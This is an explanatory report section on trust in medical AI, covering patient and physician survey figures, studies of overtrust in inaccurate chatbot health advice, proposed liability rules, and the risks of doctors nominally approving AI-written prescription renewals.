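The problem should be easier to fix than general distrust. Participants wrote a report without answering follow-up questions, but a medical chatbot can ask whether someone takes any painkillers, including ones bought without a prescription. The researchers recommend asking such questions and providing examples of good descriptions.

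### Use is rising while trust is not

Distrust doesn't reliably stop people from asking AI about their health. KFF (2026), a US health policy organisation, found in May that 29% of adults used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. Yet 44% of adults weren't confident that they could tell whether what a chatbot told them was true.

In a national poll by Ohio State University's medical centre, 42% of people were open to having AI involved in their own medical care, down from 52% in 2024 (Health Policy Institute of Ohio, *Polls*, 2026).

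Convenience explains part of the difference. In a Pew Research Center survey reported by Healthcare Dive, only 18% of respondents rated chatbots as extremely or very accurate for health information, while nearly half found them very convenient. Some people also have few alternatives. In an earlier poll, KFF (2026) found that 19% of those who had used AI for health cited being unable to afford a doctor as a major reason, and 18% said they had no regular doctor or couldn't get an appointment.

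People may also feel differently about an AI they consult than about one a hospital uses on them. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash can ignore the answer. This kind of control made people accept an imperfect model in the forecasting experiments, although the polls didn't test that explanation.

KFF found that 69% of people who had used AI for advice about their physical health trusted it to give reliable health information, compared with 18% of those who hadn't. This differs from the finding that experience with an algorithm destroys trust in it, presumably in part because people who already trusted AI were more likely to try it. Users also seldom get the immediate feedback that the forecasters got. If a chatbot wrongly attributes a headache to stress and the headache goes away, the user will probably count that as a success. Better monitoring and honest disclosure of errors would make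 medical AI safer, but could also make people trust it less.

People also rely on AI despite doubts about privacy. About four in ten of the AI users KFF surveyed had uploaded personal medical information, such as test results. Among adults who had ever done so, 65% were concerned about the privacy of that information.

People's answers also depend on how general the question is. Medical Economics' *Patients trust physicians over AI for diagnosis* (2026) reports that only 17% of Americans in a pair of surveys trusted AI as much as a human expert to diagnose health problems. But respondents reacted more favourably to a specific tool that analyses images for signs of cervical cancer. A hospital deciding whether to introduce such a tool would therefore learn little from a poll about AI in general.

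Doctors use AI more than patients do, and they too have mixed feelings. In the American Medical Association's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026), 81% of physicians reported using AI professionally, up from 38% in 2023. More than three-quarters thought it improved their ability to care for patients, but 88% were concerned about losing skills. The most common uses were summarising research and writing notes, so these figures are weak evidence of how much physicians rely on AI for clinical decisions.

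The polls are therefore evidence against the prediction that intolerance of error would cause an AI winter, at least for AI that people can ignore. They are much weaker evidence that patients would accept an AI that changes their treatment without a doctor's approval, because few patients have been offered one.

### Trusting advice that is wrong

Some people follow AI when they shouldn't. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took 150 questions that patients had posted to doctors on an online medical service and had a language model answer them. They classed 44% of the AI's answers as low in accuracy, based on ratings by four physicians. Members of the public who saw a mixture of answers correctly guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each one only about half the time. Other participants rated the inaccurate AI answers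 as about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers, and were just as inclined to follow them.

In this research's main comparison, participants didn't know who had written the answers, so their ratings show trouble recognising a wrong answer rather than a preference for a machine. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* cites the research as showing that patients often trust AI more than clinicians, even when the AI is wrong. But when the researchers named a source, participants trusted accurate AI answers more if they thought a doctor had given them. The doctors' answers averaged only about 47 words, and the AI was much worse than current models. A better model would make fewer mistakes, though the remaining ones could be just as hard for a patient to spot.

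*But it sounded confident* reports more reassuring results. Participants often recognised inaccurate medical advice from a chatbot, and inaccuracy lowered their trust more than anything else the researchers varied. Whether the chatbot sounded confident or tentative made little difference. Disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people wanted a second opinion, so a company can't rely on them to keep users safe.

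Patients usually give a doctor's opinion more weight than an AI's when they have both. Participants in *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* rarely sided with the AI when it disagreed with the doctor. Most asked the doctor to explain, reconsidered the AI's answer in light of the explanation, or saw another doctor.

That protects only people who see a doctor. In KFF's poll, 42% of those who had used AI for advice about their physical health, or about one in eight US adults, did not follow up with a doctor. Many of them probably had no need to. But the group would also include people like the ChatGPT user described in the TAIGHA paper, who tried to cut down on salt, followed the chatbot's advice and was hospitalized with bromide poisoning.

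The same person can be averse to AI and also overtrust it, since many people doubt AI in general but cannot tell which of its answers to doubt. Showing them which answers are likely to be wrong would help more than raising or lowering their overall trust.

### Who should pay

Physicians told the AMA that clear rules on liability would do more than any other regulatory action to build their trust in AI. Under the AMA's policy, which Tyroch reprints, developers of autonomous AI would be liable for it, carry suitable insurance, and accept liability in their contracts with users.

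The policy also covers other parties:

- Anyone who requires the use of an AI system, and so prevents others from reducing its risks, should bear all the liability that results.
- Anyone who imposes or enforces a gag clause about an AI's flaws or injuries to patients should be liable for any harm.
- Physicians should not be liable for an AI's performance if they neither know nor have reason to know of concerns about its quality or safety.

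These are proposals from a doctors' organisation, not law, and they favour doctors. But there is a sound argument for the rule on developers. The company can test its product on thousands of cases and correct it, while the doctor sees only her own patients.

The policy doesn't say clearly who is liable when a doctor gives an AI's decisions only nominal approval. If a doctor must release each lisinopril renewal with a click, the company can argue that its software isn't autonomous, so the rule for autonomous systems doesn't apply. The doctor can reply that she had no reason to doubt the software. A court could still follow the AMA's general principle that liability belongs with whoever could best have prevented the harm. Until courts or legislatures settle the matter, a company may gain legal protection by keeping a doctor in the process, whether or not she improves the decisions.

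*From Assistance to Autonomy*, the plan for an experiment on AI in facial surgery, summarises earlier findings that the public mostly holds physicians responsible for harm in AI-assisted care, whereas physicians more often blame developers and institutions. It also cites evidence that mock jurors did not judge clinicians more harshly for following an AI's advice when the advice matched the standard of care. That finding doesn't cover advice that is unusual but probably better, which a doctor might reject solely for fear of being sued.

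Insurers will have to price the legal risk of clinical AI. Choi and colleagues note that US patients file about 17,000 malpractice lawsuits a year, with payouts of $4 billion, or roughly $235,000 per lawsuit. In their study, people were about as ready to take legal action when a doctor reviewed the AI's output as when no doctor did. That finding gives insurers little reason to charge a hospital less for the review alone. They would have a better reason if the review were shown to prevent injuries.

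Medical boards can take away a doctor's licence. In Utah, most of the medical board wanted Doctronic's pilot suspended. But the state's agreement protects doctors from discipline merely for being the named prescriber, although it doesn't protect them from lawsuits.

### The doctor who only signs

A doctor's involvement can make patients more willing to accept AI before any error occurs. *Would you trust an AI doctor?* (Medical Xpress, 2023) describes a study of 2,472 people in which about 52% preferred a human doctor for diagnosis and 47% an AI. More people accepted the AI after hearing, for example, that their own doctor considered it superior and helpful, an endorsement that doesn't require the doctor to review every case.

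But *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients' Trust* found that people remained averse to AI even when it only assisted the doctor. They had less trust in a doctor who used it and were less inclined to seek that doctor's help. Adding a doctor's name to an AI service may therefore make the service more acceptable but reduce trust in the doctor.

The second study by Choi and colleagues suggests that a nominal reviewer does little for the hospital's reputation after an error. She may do more for the developer, by giving patients and courts a person to hold responsible. The public tends to blame physicians, which suggests that she would take much of the blame, but showing how much would require an experiment that measures blame of the doctor, the hospital and the developer separately.

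Her exposure could be much greater than an ordinary doctor's. A doctor who handles 40 renewals a day herself, and makes a harmful error in five of every 10,000, makes about five such errors over 230 working days. If she instead releases 200 AI-written renewals an hour for eight hours a day, she spends 18 seconds on each. Even if only two in 10,000 are harmful, she releases about 74 harmful renewals a year. Each patient faces less risk than before, but she is responsible for about 16 times as many harmful errors.

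She arguably doesn't own those outcomes in Parsons and Rodman's sense. She could still be responsible for which patients are eligible, and the company could be responsible for errors that nobody could be expected to catch in 18 seconds.

A clinic could test whether patients would still trust a doctor's signature if they knew what it involved. It might tell some patients that "a doctor approves every renewal" and tell others that the doctor spends about 18 seconds on each. If both groups signed up for the service at the same rate, patients would be accepting it as it really is. If many in the second group stayed away, the clinic would know that the signature had reassured people only because they misunderstood it.
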